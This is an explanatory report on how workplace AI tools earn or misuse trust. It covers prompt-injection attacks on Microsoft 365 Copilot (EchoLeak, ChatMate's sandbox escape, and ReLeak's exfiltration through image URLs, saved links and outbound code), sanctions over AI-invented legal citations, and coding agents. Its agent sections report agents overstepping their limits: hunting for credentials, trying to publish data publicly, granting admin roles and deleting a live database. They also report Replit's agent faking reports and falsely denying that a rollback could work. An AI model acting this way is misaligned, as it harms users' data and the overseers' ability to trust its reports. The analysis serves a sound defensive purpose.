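The ChatMate attack disproved the assumption that code written by the assistant stays in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to prevent harm. Rubrik Zero Labs, the research group of a data security company, showed that a malicious document could make Copilot run code that escaped from the sandbox and connected to the attacker. The attacker could then send new requests and react to the replies, whereas an attacker using EchoLeak had to write all instructions in advance. Callahan reports that the underlying flaw was in Azure Kubernetes Service, a Microsoft system for running software in isolated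 containers. The flaw was a conventional programming mistake that an outsider could reach through the injection. Microsoft fixed it in June 2026 and paid the researchers $48,000. They presented the flaw at the Black Hat security conference that summer.

Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, announced three more attacks on 3 December 2026. He works at Cato Networks, which had bought Aim Security. As in EchoLeak, the victim only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question while the attacker's email sat unread in her inbox. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes how the data got out in each attack:

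- Copilot put the data into the address of an image, which Bing then fetched. Microsoft fixed this on 15 November.
- Copilot saved a document containing a link, which Microsoft's background software followed. Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports that this happened between one and eight minutes after the chat ended, although nobody had opened the document. Microsoft fixed it on 11 November.
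- Copilot ran code that contacted an outside server directly, even though Microsoft's documentation described the sandbox as blocking outgoing traffic. Microsoft fixed this on 17 September.

Two of these routes resemble earlier ones, since SearchLeak had also used Bing's image service and ChatMate had also escaped from the sandbox. Microsoft says it looks for variants when somebody reports a flaw. Microsoft may have missed these two, or they may have been different enough that the earlier repairs couldn't have covered them. Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August, so Microsoft took four to seven weeks to fix the sandbox and about 12 to 16 weeks to fix each of the others.

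PointGuard AI's *Three Copilot CVEs Land in One Patch Tuesday* lists three more critical flaws in Copilot products that Microsoft announced on 7 May 2026.

### No known victims

Nobody knows of a real attack, but that is reassuring only to the extent that an attack would have been noticed. An EchoLeak victim would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken link or image. The attacker could also get Copilot not to mention his email in its answer.

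Microsoft's advisory for CoSnitch lists "Exploited:No". Microsoft runs the servers and can search its own records, so this is better evidence than a customer's impression that nothing happened. But the advisory doesn't explain how Microsoft reached that conclusion, and the strength of the evidence depends on how many attacks its investigators would detect. Suppose there was a 10% chance that criminals had used a particular flaw. If investigators would detect half of such attacks, finding none lowers the chance to about 5%. If they would detect only one in ten, the chance falls only to about 9%.

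Ordinary businesses have used a milder version of the technique. Microsoft found more than 50 hidden prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, placed behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. A person who clicks the button expects a summary, but the prompt also tries to make their assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. This could influence which supplier a purchasing department chooses. Microsoft's count doesn't measure how many recommendations changed as a result. Microsoft has added protections and says that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour.

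### Whose words is she trusting?

EchoLeak and ReLeak could work whether or not anyone believed Copilot's answers. The data left when the answer appeared or soon afterwards, so checking the answer against its source would not have reduced the loss. These attacks depended on the company trusting the assistant enough to connect it to both confidential files and incoming mail.

Other injections do depend on the user believing the answer. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) describes a flaw from March 2026 that allowed hidden instructions in emails or files to shape Copilot's summaries and lead users into harmful actions. An employee who receives an ordinary phishing email can examine the sender's address. In a summary, the same request would appear in Copilot's words, inside a program that her employer provides. In the terms of Schlicker and colleagues'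 model, the sender is a relevant cue that is available in the inbox but may not be in the summary. If she trusts the summary because she trusts the mail program, she may trust a request that came from a stranger.

The supplier in the purchasing example could benefit from such an attack without stealing anything. If its email led Copilot to report a notice period of sixty days when the contract requires ninety, the customer might give notice too late and have to pay for another term.

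An attacker can also exploit the trust between colleagues. Microsoft warns that an assistant able to send messages on a user's behalf could send phishing links to her colleagues. Those messages would pass the usual checks for forged senders because they would really come from her account, even though an outsider had decided what to write.

Organisations can make a similar mistake with search results. Only staff can search a company's index, so a security review might class everything in it as internal, even though it includes emails from outsiders. In an example from Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak*, an employee asks about earnings reports, and Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with genuine company data. A document's presence in the index shows that the employee may read it, but doesn't show who wrote it.

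The researchers who found these flaws tested Copilot, not its users, so their reports don't show whether employees expect a stranger's email to influence an answer or would notice if it did. An experiment could give two groups the same false request, one group in an email from an unknown sender and the other in an assistant's summary, and compare how many people act on it. The experimenters could first ask participants who they think can influence such a summary. Participants who name only their colleagues and Microsoft would already be underestimating the risk.

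Many of the companies that delayed Copilot did so because it might expose confidential data. They may have been worried mainly about employees snooping, but these attacks were another good reason to wait.

### Making the model harder to steer

Microsoft divides its defences into probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to succeed, and deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail.

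Training belongs to the first kind. Developers can train a model to give the user's instructions priority over anything in an email that looks like an instruction. Microsoft also uses a method called Spotlighting, which changes outside text so that the model can recognise it. The software can put markers around the text, insert a special character between all the words, or encode the whole passage. It then tells the model never to obey instructions in text altered this way. This gives the model a useful hint, but the model still has to read the text to summarise it, and nothing forces it to follow the rule.

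A third method is to filter incoming text before the model uses it. Microsoft's filter, Prompt Shields, is a classifier trained on known attacks in several languages. David C is wary of filters that look for known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

Microsoft's account gives no success rate for any of these methods. It describes a public contest in which more than 800 people tried to defeat such defences, producing over 370,000 prompts for researchers to study, but these figures don't show how many attempts succeeded.

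ReLeak provides more direct evidence, though it is hard to generalise from. Faisal reports that Microsoft's injection protections blocked none of the three attacks. But security researchers publish the attacks that succeed, and Cato might have tried thousands that failed, so we can't infer from these three what share of all attacks the protections stop.

Even a very good filter is vulnerable to persistence. Suppose it stops 99% of differently worded attacks, and each wording has an independent chance of getting through. The probability that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

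1 − 0.99ⁿ

which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. Real attempts resemble one another, so a filter that stops one will often stop the next, and the attacker's chances could be lower than this. They could also be higher if he learns from each failure. Cato used AI agents to search for weaknesses and refine its attacks, according to Pixel Magazine, which makes hundreds of attempts cheap. David C recommends keeping detailed logs partly because an attacker will probably have to refine his method, and the failed attempts could give him away.

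A stricter filter would also stop more legitimate mail. Suppose a company receives 40,000 outside emails a day, four of which contain an attack, and its filter catches 95% of attacks but wrongly flags 0.5% of everything else. It would flag about 200 harmless emails and about four attacks a day. Staff who find that nearly all flagged emails are harmless may start to ignore the flags or ask for exceptions, and important messages could go missing. Microsoft's *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks* lists false positives among the drawbacks of probabilistic defences.

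### Limiting what the model can do

A system can also assume that the model may be fooled and limit what it can do afterwards. David C recommends dropping a model's privileges to the level of the person whose text it is processing, a rule that came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. An assistant that had just read the supplier's email would then have no more access to the company's files than the supplier has. An injected instruction to collect confidential contracts would fail because the assistant couldn't open them.

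But the employee may want to know whether the supplier's email agrees with the signed contract, and the assistant can't answer without reading both. A strict version of the rule would prevent some of the most useful things an assistant does with email.

A more flexible approach is information-flow control, in which software labels text by its origin and restricts where it can go and what it can influence. For example, an isolated model with no access to company files could read the supplier's email and return only the notice period, as a number of days. A second model could compare that number with the contract without reading the email. Any instructions an attacker hid in the email would reach only the isolated model, which could not leak the files. Microsoft has developed such a system, FIDES, which it describes as a deterministic way of preventing injection in AI agents.

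This protects the contract, but the notice period could still be wrong. If the email misstates it, the isolated model will pass the error on unchanged, and the second model has to detect the discrepancy. Even if the system were completely secure against injection, a dishonest supplier could therefore still mislead the employee with a false sentence that contains no hidden instruction.

Deterministic defences also depend on the software that implements them. A sandbox that blocks all outgoing traffic would have stopped the third ReLeak attack, even if the attacker fully controlled the model. Microsoft's sandbox was supposed to block this traffic, but the researchers got around the rule. The list of approved addresses in EchoLeak worked as intended, but it included an address it shouldn't have. Infrastructure is meant to provide such guarantees, but a company that relies on them still needs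 evidence that they work.

File permissions limit the damage from an injection, but they can't stop it. Suppose an attacker emails all 2,000 employees of a company, and the attack independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding with each of them. If a successful attack always leaks the salary file when the targeted employee can open it, the file has about a 0.5% chance of leaking if five people have access and an 86% chance if all 2,000 do. Correcting the mistake that left the salary file open to everyone would protect it from outsiders as well as from curious colleagues. Microsoft also recommends sensitivity labels and data loss prevention rules, although the fault of early 2026 showed that these can fail for weeks.

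The last defence is to require the user's approval. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the employee has to approve and send it herself. This should stop many unintended actions if she reads the draft carefully, but it is weaker if she trusts the assistant and approves whatever it writes. It wouldn't have stopped EchoLeak, where the image loaded without the user's approval. User approval depends on calibrated trust more than the other defences do, because someone who thinks a stranger may have influenced a draft will read it differently from someone who thinks only her employer's software could have produced it.

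### Whether anyone can solve it

Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection an "inherent risk" of modern language models and says that detecting every case with certainty remains an open research problem. It advises developers to assume that some attacks will succeed, because no single defence is sufficient. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, and he warns buyers about products that claim to stop it. Cato judged after ReLeak that "too little progress has been made", though Cato sells AI security.

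These statements mainly concern whether a model can be made to distinguish instructions from data. They are compatible with Microsoft's claim that FIDES can prevent injection by design, because FIDES limits what untrusted text can influence even if the model remains easy to fool. The disagreement that matters to buyers is over how much the restrictions reduce the assistant's usefulness and whether the vendor has applied them everywhere the assistant can send data. ReLeak showed that in the summer of 2026 Microsoft had not applied them to images, saved files or code.

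David C adds that if an organisation can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be suitable for a language model. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which became common as websites adopted databases without protecting them. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after about a decade of break-ins, and became rare once safer methods were the default. Developers are adding AI assistants to most kinds of software before they have a comparable remedy.

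## Errors from approved AI tools in law firms and consultancies

An assistant can also produce false information without an outsider attacking it. Since at least 2023, American courts have penalised lawyers for citing cases that an AI tool invented, and by 2025 some of those lawyers were using tools that their firms had built or trained them to use. In Australia, Deloitte gave back part of its fee for a government report with similar errors. The court cases are especially useful because several lawyers had to explain to a judge, under penalty of perjury, what they had trusted and why they hadn't checked it.

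### A law firm's own platform

In January 2025, lawyers for a family suing Walmart over a fire asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Wyoming to keep certain evidence out of the trial. Their request, called a motion in limine, cited nine cases, eight of which did not exist. According to the court's *Order on Sanctions and Other Disciplinary Action* (2025), the false cases came from MX2.law, an in-house AI platform at the national law firm Morgan & Morgan. Rudwin Ayala, who wrote the motion, had uploaded his draft to the platform and typed requests such as "add more case law regarding motions in limine".

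In *Declaration of T. Michael Morgan in Response to Order to Show Cause*, Morgan (2025) told the court that Ayala, whom he supervised, "mistakenly thought" the firm's AI tool "was fully capable of researching and drafting briefs". This is explicit evidence that a lawyer trusted his firm's tool too much, but it is second-hand, and the firm had an interest in presenting the failure as one man's misunderstanding. It also doesn't show whether Ayala trusted the tool because his firm supplied it or because he thought any modern AI could do legal research.

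The firm had approved the tool, but not for this use. It introduced the tool to its lawyers, including Ayala, in November 2024, and Morgan gave the court evidence that staff had been trained not to use it as Ayala did. Ayala also seems to have had access to Westlaw, one of the two main American databases of court decisions, because his other filings cited real cases with Westlaw's reference numbers. Only one of the nine cases was real, so looking up any two would have revealed at least one fake.

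The motion also had the signatures of Morgan and the local counsel, Taly Goody. Neither had read it, and both relied on Ayala's experience. The judge pointed out that even a quick look would have raised doubts, because the false citations had no page references and gave only a year instead of a full date. He fined Ayala $3,000 and the other two $1,000 each, and removed Ayala from the case. The firm paid the other side's costs and added a box that users must tick before each session to acknowledge the tool's limitations.

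### An outline that passed between two firms

In *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in California, most of the lawyers responsible for the false citations didn't know that anyone had used AI. Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, prepared an outline with Westlaw's AI tool, Google's public chatbot Gemini, and CoCounsel, a legal assistant he had recently been introduced to through a firm training session. He emailed the outline to lawyers at K&L Gates, who used it to write a ten-page brief. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025) published the sanctions order and the lawyers' sworn explanations.

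Nobody established which tool was at fault. Copeland could not rule out that he had copied something wrongly. The false cases could have come from Gemini, so *Lacey* doesn't prove that a specialist legal tool failed.

Copeland was preparing for a trial due to start on the day of the filing deadline. He knew the state bar's guidance on AI, which reminds lawyers of the risk of false output. He wrote that he had assumed somebody would check the citations, but that nobody did "in our haste to meet the filing deadline."

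The lawyers at K&L Gates gave a different reason. One partner explained that, after years of working with Copeland and his firm, "I did not doubt the accuracy of any of those citations." An associate had once worked at Ellis George and, because of that firm's standards, believed the outline had already been checked. He had used Westlaw to verify the cases he found himself, so lack of time does not fully explain why he did not check the outline.

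K&L Gates had blocked its staff from using CoCounsel until they completed training on it, but this had no effect on an outline that another firm sent by email.

Michael Wilner, the retired judge handling the dispute over documents, looked up some of the cases because he found them persuasive. When he told the lawyers that he couldn't verify two of the authorities, they removed the false material he had identified and refiled the brief with about half a dozen AI errors still in it. The K&L Gates partner had thought the problem was probably limited to those two and caused by trouble with formatting and uploading. An invented quotation is a reason to check every citation, because it suggests a problem with how the research was done, whereas a typing slip in one citation may well leave the others fine. Even checking just five of the 27 citations at random would have had an 89% chance of including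 at least one of the nine wrong ones.

Wilner ordered the two firms to pay $31,100. He also threw out the brief and denied the client's request for documents, so the lawyers' mistake harmed their client too.

### Two sets of AI tools at Deloitte

In December 2024, Australia's employment department hired Deloitte to review the IT system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. Deloitte's final report, dated 4 July 2025, cited two books and an article that did not exist. It also attributed a quotation to paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order that had no such paragraphs.

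Deloitte sent the department a corrected report on 26 September. Accounting Times reported that it discloses the use of a version of GPT-4o that the department licensed and hosted in its own part of Microsoft's cloud. The department had approved this model for analysing computer code, and Deloitte linked the false citations to other tools in a letter that the Department of Finance (2025) later released. Deloitte's staff had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, the firm's own AI platform, to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format citations". A reader who saw only the disclosure in the report could easily conclude that GPT-4o invented the sources.

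That second task may have seemed clerical, which could explain why nobody thought it risky. But completing a citation, unlike formatting one, requires new facts. If a draft footnote had only an author and a subject, the model had to supply a title and publisher.

In the letter, Deloitte described MyAssist as "enterprise grade" and said that hosting it in a private cloud kept prompts and answers confidential. Neither assurance was about whether the books existed. Deloitte had also trained everyone on the project to compare AI output with the sources. Its reviewers corrected some errors but missed others, and Deloitte did not explain why. The case shows that a company's own approved platform can be involved in a serious mistake, but not that its approved status made anyone less careful.

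The client checked the footnotes too. Emails released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that an official sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems three days before the final report. Nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. This kind of check can find a broken link to a real source but would miss an invented book that has no link.

Academics noticed the false sources, and a journalist took their concerns to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations in August. The next month, the department complained in a letter to Deloitte that nobody had told it AI was the cause. Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use. The department asked Deloitte to return the final instalment of A$97,587.11. Paoli (2025) reported that Deloitte would refund part of the report's cost of about US$290,000. Deloitte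 maintained that the errors did not affect its findings.

### Lawyers who trusted the vendor

In August, Capriel (2026) reported in *State Farm Attys Admit Filing Motions Full Of AI Hallucinations* that lawyers for State Farm, the opposing party in *Lacey*, had admitted that their own motions contained false cases and quotations. The errors apparently came from purpose-built AI software.

*Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, a 2026 LLRX review, quotes the lawyer who gave the strongest explanation for relying on such a tool. The lawyer had hesitated to use AI because of "horror stories" about invented cases, then began using a legal drafting program called EVE. The vendor gave presentations at the law firm and, the lawyer told the court, "assured me in training sessions there were safeguards in place to minimize hallucinations". The setting appears to have overcome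 the lawyer's doubt. Unlike a data-security certificate, the assurance was about the model's answers, but it promised only to minimise hallucinations, so the lawyer still needed to check for them.

In another case that LLRX describes, a lawyer said they had relied on Lexis+ AI, a research assistant from the owner of the other main legal database, because of "the platform's reputation and its explicit assurance of citation accuracy". The court imposed a $3,500 fine.

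Lawyers who face a penalty have a reason to blame the vendor, and some are mistaken about what went wrong. Bloomberg Government's *Texas Attorney Sanctioned Over AI-Generated Citations in Filing* describes a lawyer who first blamed over-reliance on a Westlaw tool. He later realised that he had pasted his draft into ChatGPT to improve the writing, and that ChatGPT had changed his citations. Spill's *Court finds AI hallucinations in filing by former state senate candidate* describes a lawyer who implied that an established research platform had produced her false citations, but there was no evidence for it.

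### What the vendors promised and what Stanford found

The vendors had encouraged lawyers to trust their tools. *Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 Stanford study, collected the vendors' claims. Casetext had promised that its tool CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw and later bought Casetext, wrote that its AI avoided hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw".

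That last claim encourages customers to trust a model because they trust the database it reads from. This is partly reasonable, because a model that works from real court decisions has less to invent. But like Copilot with the supplier's contracts, it can still misread a document or use one that no longer applies.

LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* quotes the results of a test in which researchers put legal questions to the tools. Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI gave false or misleading answers to more than one question in six, and a third of the answers from Westlaw's AI research tool contained a hallucination. All three did better than GPT-4, a general-purpose model.

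The published version, *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), counts an answer as hallucinated if it includes a false statement or wrongly claims that a source supports a statement, so these rates cover more than invented cases. In an example from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, Lexis+ AI applied a standard from a real abortion case that the Supreme Court had since overruled. LexisNexis had promised only that its *linked citations* would be free of hallucinations, so an answer could link to a real case, as promised, and still be wrong about the law.

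Critics objected that the first version of the study tested Thomson Reuters' Practical Law tool but not Westlaw's AI research tool. The researchers said Thomson Reuters had refused their repeated requests for access to the Westlaw tool, according to a report reproduced by Practice Source. After they added that tool to the study, the company said it agreed with the spirit of the research. LexisNexis later changed the title of a blog post from "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" linked citations.

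LLRX's 2026 review calls the Stanford test outdated and says it is foolish to use its figures against today's products. That is fair, since the models have improved a great deal. The newer figures come from vendors. Thomson Reuters' *When AI hallucinations hit the courtroom* puts professional tools at 95% accuracy or better and public AI at 60% to 70%. A vendor's comparison of its own kind of product with its competitors' doesn't replace an independent test, and even if the 95% figure is right, a lawyer still has to check the answers. If each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a brief based on ten answers has a 40% chance of at least one error. At the 2024 error rate of one in six, the chance would be 84%.

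Vendors now emphasise checking. Thomson Reuters rebuilt CoCounsel in 2026 so that lawyers can open the source of each citation, according to *The Weekly Inference*, a column by the law firm Steptoe. This makes checking quicker, but the doctors who used CORA were more likely to accept a wrong answer when its citation looked convincing.

### Haste, colleagues or the approved tool

Lawyers make the same mistake with public chatbots. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known early case, lawyers cited decisions invented by ChatGPT and were fined $5,000. Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026) reports that a Kansas judge fined one lawyer $5,000 and two others $3,000 each over ChatGPT's false citations in a patent dispute. No legal software vendor had promised these lawyers anything about ChatGPT, so the mistake can happen without an approved setting. A federal judge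 in the Eastern District of Pennsylvania sanctioned two lawyers over unchecked AI citations and warned others against "the easy way" of meeting "economic and time goals".

Haste could therefore explain all of these cases. The reasons that lawyers gave are more varied:

| Lawyer | Knew AI was involved? | What they relied on, or why they did not check |
|---|---|---|
| Ayala | Yes | Thought the firm's tool could research and draft briefs |
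| Morgan | No | Ayala's experience |
| Goody | No | Ayala's experience |
| Copeland | Yes | Busy with a trial; assumed somebody would check |
| K&L Gates partner | No | Long experience of Copeland and his firm |
| K&L Gates associate | No | The standards of Copeland's firm |
| User of EVE | Yes | Assurances in the vendor's training sessions |
| User of Lexis+ AI | Yes | The platform's reputation and promise of accuracy |

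Three of the four lawyers who knew about the AI pointed to the tool or its vendor. That is some evidence that an approved or reputable setting contributed, but LLRX chose its two examples because they involved trust in vendors' claims. The four who didn't know about the AI had all trusted a colleague. Their trust in a respected lawyer or firm also transferred to text that a model had helped write. They never saw the software, so no label on it could have warned them.

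Trust can also affect which citations a lawyer checks when time is short. A lawyer with an hour left will probably start with the citations that seem least reliable, and leave an approved tool's citations until last if they seem safe. The K&L Gates associate did something similar when he checked his own cases but not Copeland's.

### The comparison that would settle it

Counting sanctions can't show whether approved tools make lawyers less careful, because the count depends on how many people use each tool and how often it is wrong:

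faulty filings = AI-assisted drafts × share with a false citation × share of those that nobody corrects

Suppose lawyers write 100,000 drafts with approved tools, 4% of which contain a false citation, and miss the error in half of those. They write another 50,000 with public chatbots, 20% of which contain a false citation, and miss the error in a fifth of those. Courts would receive 2,000 faulty filings from each kind of tool, even though lawyers missed false citations two and a half times as often when using the approved ones. The approved tools would still be safer, because 2% of drafts written with them would become faulty filings, compared with 4% for the chatbots.

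Only the last term in the formula bears on trust. To compare it fairly between approved and unapproved tools, researchers would need drafts with similar false citations, written by similar lawyers under similar deadlines. Law firms could approximate it from their own records. Lawyers normally look up cases in Westlaw or Lexis, whichever tool suggested them, so a firm could work out what share of the cases cited in each filing anyone had opened there beforehand. If haste alone explained the unchecked citations, lawyers would check fewer as a deadline approached, but at the same rate for both kinds of tool. If they checked the approved tool's citations less often even with a week to spare, haste could not explain the difference.

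An experiment could rule out differences between the lawyers. Researchers could give every participant the same draft containing false citations, and tell some that it came from the firm's research tool and others that it came from a public chatbot. They should tell a third group that a senior colleague wrote it, because that assurance misled most of the lawyers in *Wadsworth* and *Lacey*.

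## Coding agents and in-house AI tools with company credentials

A coding agent's mistake may do damage as soon as the agent runs a command, whereas a lawyer can still read a brief before it goes to court. These agents are language models that write software and carry out tasks through tools developers have used for years, such as a terminal, a code repository or a database console. Developers have good reasons to trust those tools, but a terminal will also run mistaken commands.

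### Working as the developer

Suppose a developer at the purchasing department's company asks an agent why a report on supplier contracts keeps coming out empty. She starts the agent in her terminal, so the computer treats the agent's commands as hers. If her settings files contain a token for the code repository and a password for the live contracts database, the agent can normally use both. The database's password check doesn't show whether she or the agent chose the command.

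*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about Anthropic's coding agent, describes some entries from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. One agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and another tried to change the structure of a live production database. In an example adapted from the log, an agent hit a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials. No attacker was involved, and Anthropic attributes the incidents to overeager agents taking steps towards the user's goal that the user never authorised.

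A repository keeps earlier versions of the code, so a developer can usually reverse an agent's bad edit. But it can't restore a customer database, and some repository commands discard work she hasn't yet saved there. If she has relied on version history for years, she could feel safer than she is when the agent moves from editing files to running commands.

### What people approve

An approval prompt is meant to catch such mistakes. The software shows the user an action the agent proposes and doesn't carry it out until she approves. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code's original default setting required approval for every file change and terminal command. Users could also turn off the prompts for certain commands or for all of them.

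Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic figure was 93%. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If three commands in every hundred deserve refusal, a developer who reads everything and refuses those three will approve 97%. A developer who refuses three at random will also approve 97%, but will catch on average only 3% of the bad commands. Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests they look at plans more closely, but they could also be rejecting plans for harmless reasons, such as wanting a different design.

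A better test is to show people a command they ought to refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which the software would not run. Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, a separate model that decides whether to block an action. The published totals give this breakdown:

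| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share blocked only to 89.6%.

Anthropic sells the product and used these results to justify replacing the prompts. The testers also weren't working on their own code, and developers with something to lose might be more careful. But even if those developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still approve 59% of them.

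### Fatigue or earned trust

Experienced users rely on automatic approval more than new users do. Anthropic studied this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Blockchain News reports that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Anthropic calls the increase "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some users may be changing a cautious default to suit themselves (text reposted by The Greek Courier, 2026).

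The same users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Fatigue alone doesn't easily explain this. They may have stopped approving each step and started watching the work as a whole, as a manager might with a competent new colleague. However, an agent that doesn't stop for approval may do more in each turn, which gives the user more to interrupt. People who had bad experiences early on may also have quit before their 750th session, leaving a more trusting group.

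The results from the paid testers look more like fatigue. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. But fifty harmless prompts are also some evidence that the next one will be harmless, so learning could account for part of the decline. Unless the vendor randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, the testers who had answered 50 prompts by then may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

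To distinguish fatigue from growing trust, researchers could follow the same developers for several months on their own projects and occasionally show them a dangerous command that the software won't run. Fatigue should fade overnight, but trust built on experience should persist. If the developers catch fewer of these commands as each day goes on but recover by the next morning, they are probably tired. If they catch fewer even at the start of the day as the months pass, growing trust is the likelier cause, and it would be excessive unless the agent had become correspondingly safer. Developers who quickly approve routine commands but still stop the dangerous ones would have well-calibrated trust.

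Neither the approval figures nor the experiment can show whether developers trust the agent because they trust the terminal. To test this, researchers would have to show some developers the commands in their usual terminal and others the same commands in an unfamiliar program, then compare how many dangerous ones each group refuses.

### Letting a second model approve

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, unless a user or administrator had already chosen another setting. In this mode, a classifier takes over most approvals. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, because those might lead it to allow something harmful.

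In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, although with so few cases the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" a set of proposed code changes doesn't give permission to overwrite the repository's shared history.

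Anthropic also describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. In one, the agent could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to stop processes and delete jobs, which would have shut down training runs on hundreds of chips. In the last, somebody asked for read-only access to billing information, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control. These examples show that an agent can attempt seriously damaging actions during a routine task inside the company that built it. We can't tell from them how often auto mode works, because Anthropic chose them to promote it and doesn't list the actions that got through.

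The prompts would also have given someone the chance to stop all three actions, but that person might not have noticed them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which is sensible if they have only a few to review and enough time to do it.

### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app for SaaStr, his community for software entrepreneurs. He used Replit, whose AI agent writes software from ordinary instructions, a practice known as vibe coding. Replit advertised itself as "The safest place for vibe coding". After nine days, the agent deleted the app's live database, which SaaStr says contained records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

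The version Lemkin was working on and the live version used "the same single database", but he had assumed they were separate and that his experiments couldn't affect the live data. He had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. A company can enforce a freeze by setting its repository to reject changes. Lemkin only told the agent not to make any, an instruction that SaaStr says he repeated in eleven warnings in capital letters.

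These mistakes came mainly from his trust in Replit's infrastructure, which he thought included a separation that didn't exist, not from a belief that the agent was reliable. AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) recounts that, before the deletion, he had complained that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and reports.

Afterwards, the agent described the deletion as "a catastrophic failure on my part" and said it had panicked when database queries came back empty, according to Fortune (2025). This account is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its earlier behaviour whether or not it is true.

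The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, could not restore the database. He believed it, but the rollback worked when he tried it. The Stack notes that Replit had already documented in its quick-start guide that rollbacks covered database changes. The infrastructure had preserved the data, but Lemkin nearly lost it because he believed what the model told him about rollbacks.

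SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. But it worked inside Replit and carried the company's name, so a user could easily expect it to know how Replit worked. That would be trust transfer, though Lemkin has not said this is why he believed the agent's claim about recovery. He later told Fortune that if he had known more about how unreliable AI is, the deletion would still have happened, but he would have challenged that claim.

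Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". The company began separating development databases from production ones, a change that Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes as initially in beta. Replit also improved its restore system, gave the agent access to the documentation, and announced a mode that let users plan with the agent without letting it change anything. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a code freeze.

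Replit's current documentation says that the agent cannot modify the production database and reads its contents from a read-only copy. But changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database still reach the production database when the user publishes the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for approval. If the user renames a column but doesn't confirm the rename when asked, publishing deletes that column's data, so the user still has to read the prompt carefully.

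### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of its own AI tools. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, an accusation North Korea rejects. Binance published its initial findings on 3 November, and *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) describes them in detail.

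| Date | What happened | What the attackers gained |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer on the wallet team installed a tampered version of Homebrew, a program that installs other software | Knowledge of the team's roles |
| September | A fake recruiter sent another engineer an "assignment" containing malware | Control of his work computer |
| 20 October | The attackers used that computer and an internal AI tool | Control of two more engineers' computers, including that of the June victim |
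| 29 October | They used a stolen token to deploy software from one of those computers | Access to the wallets they emptied |

The title *Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) overstates the role of AI. The engineer in June was trying to install an AI coding tool, but the malware came in the copy of Homebrew, which developers also use to install ordinary software. Binance detected the problem, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers got back in through the fake job interview.

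Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the only new element in the attack was the victim's own AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he lists the other methods as the tampered installer, the fake recruiter, the malicious file, the reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission. "None of it required a model," he said. Cybore sells software that looks for suspicious activity in video calls, so he has an interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but his list matches Binance's account.

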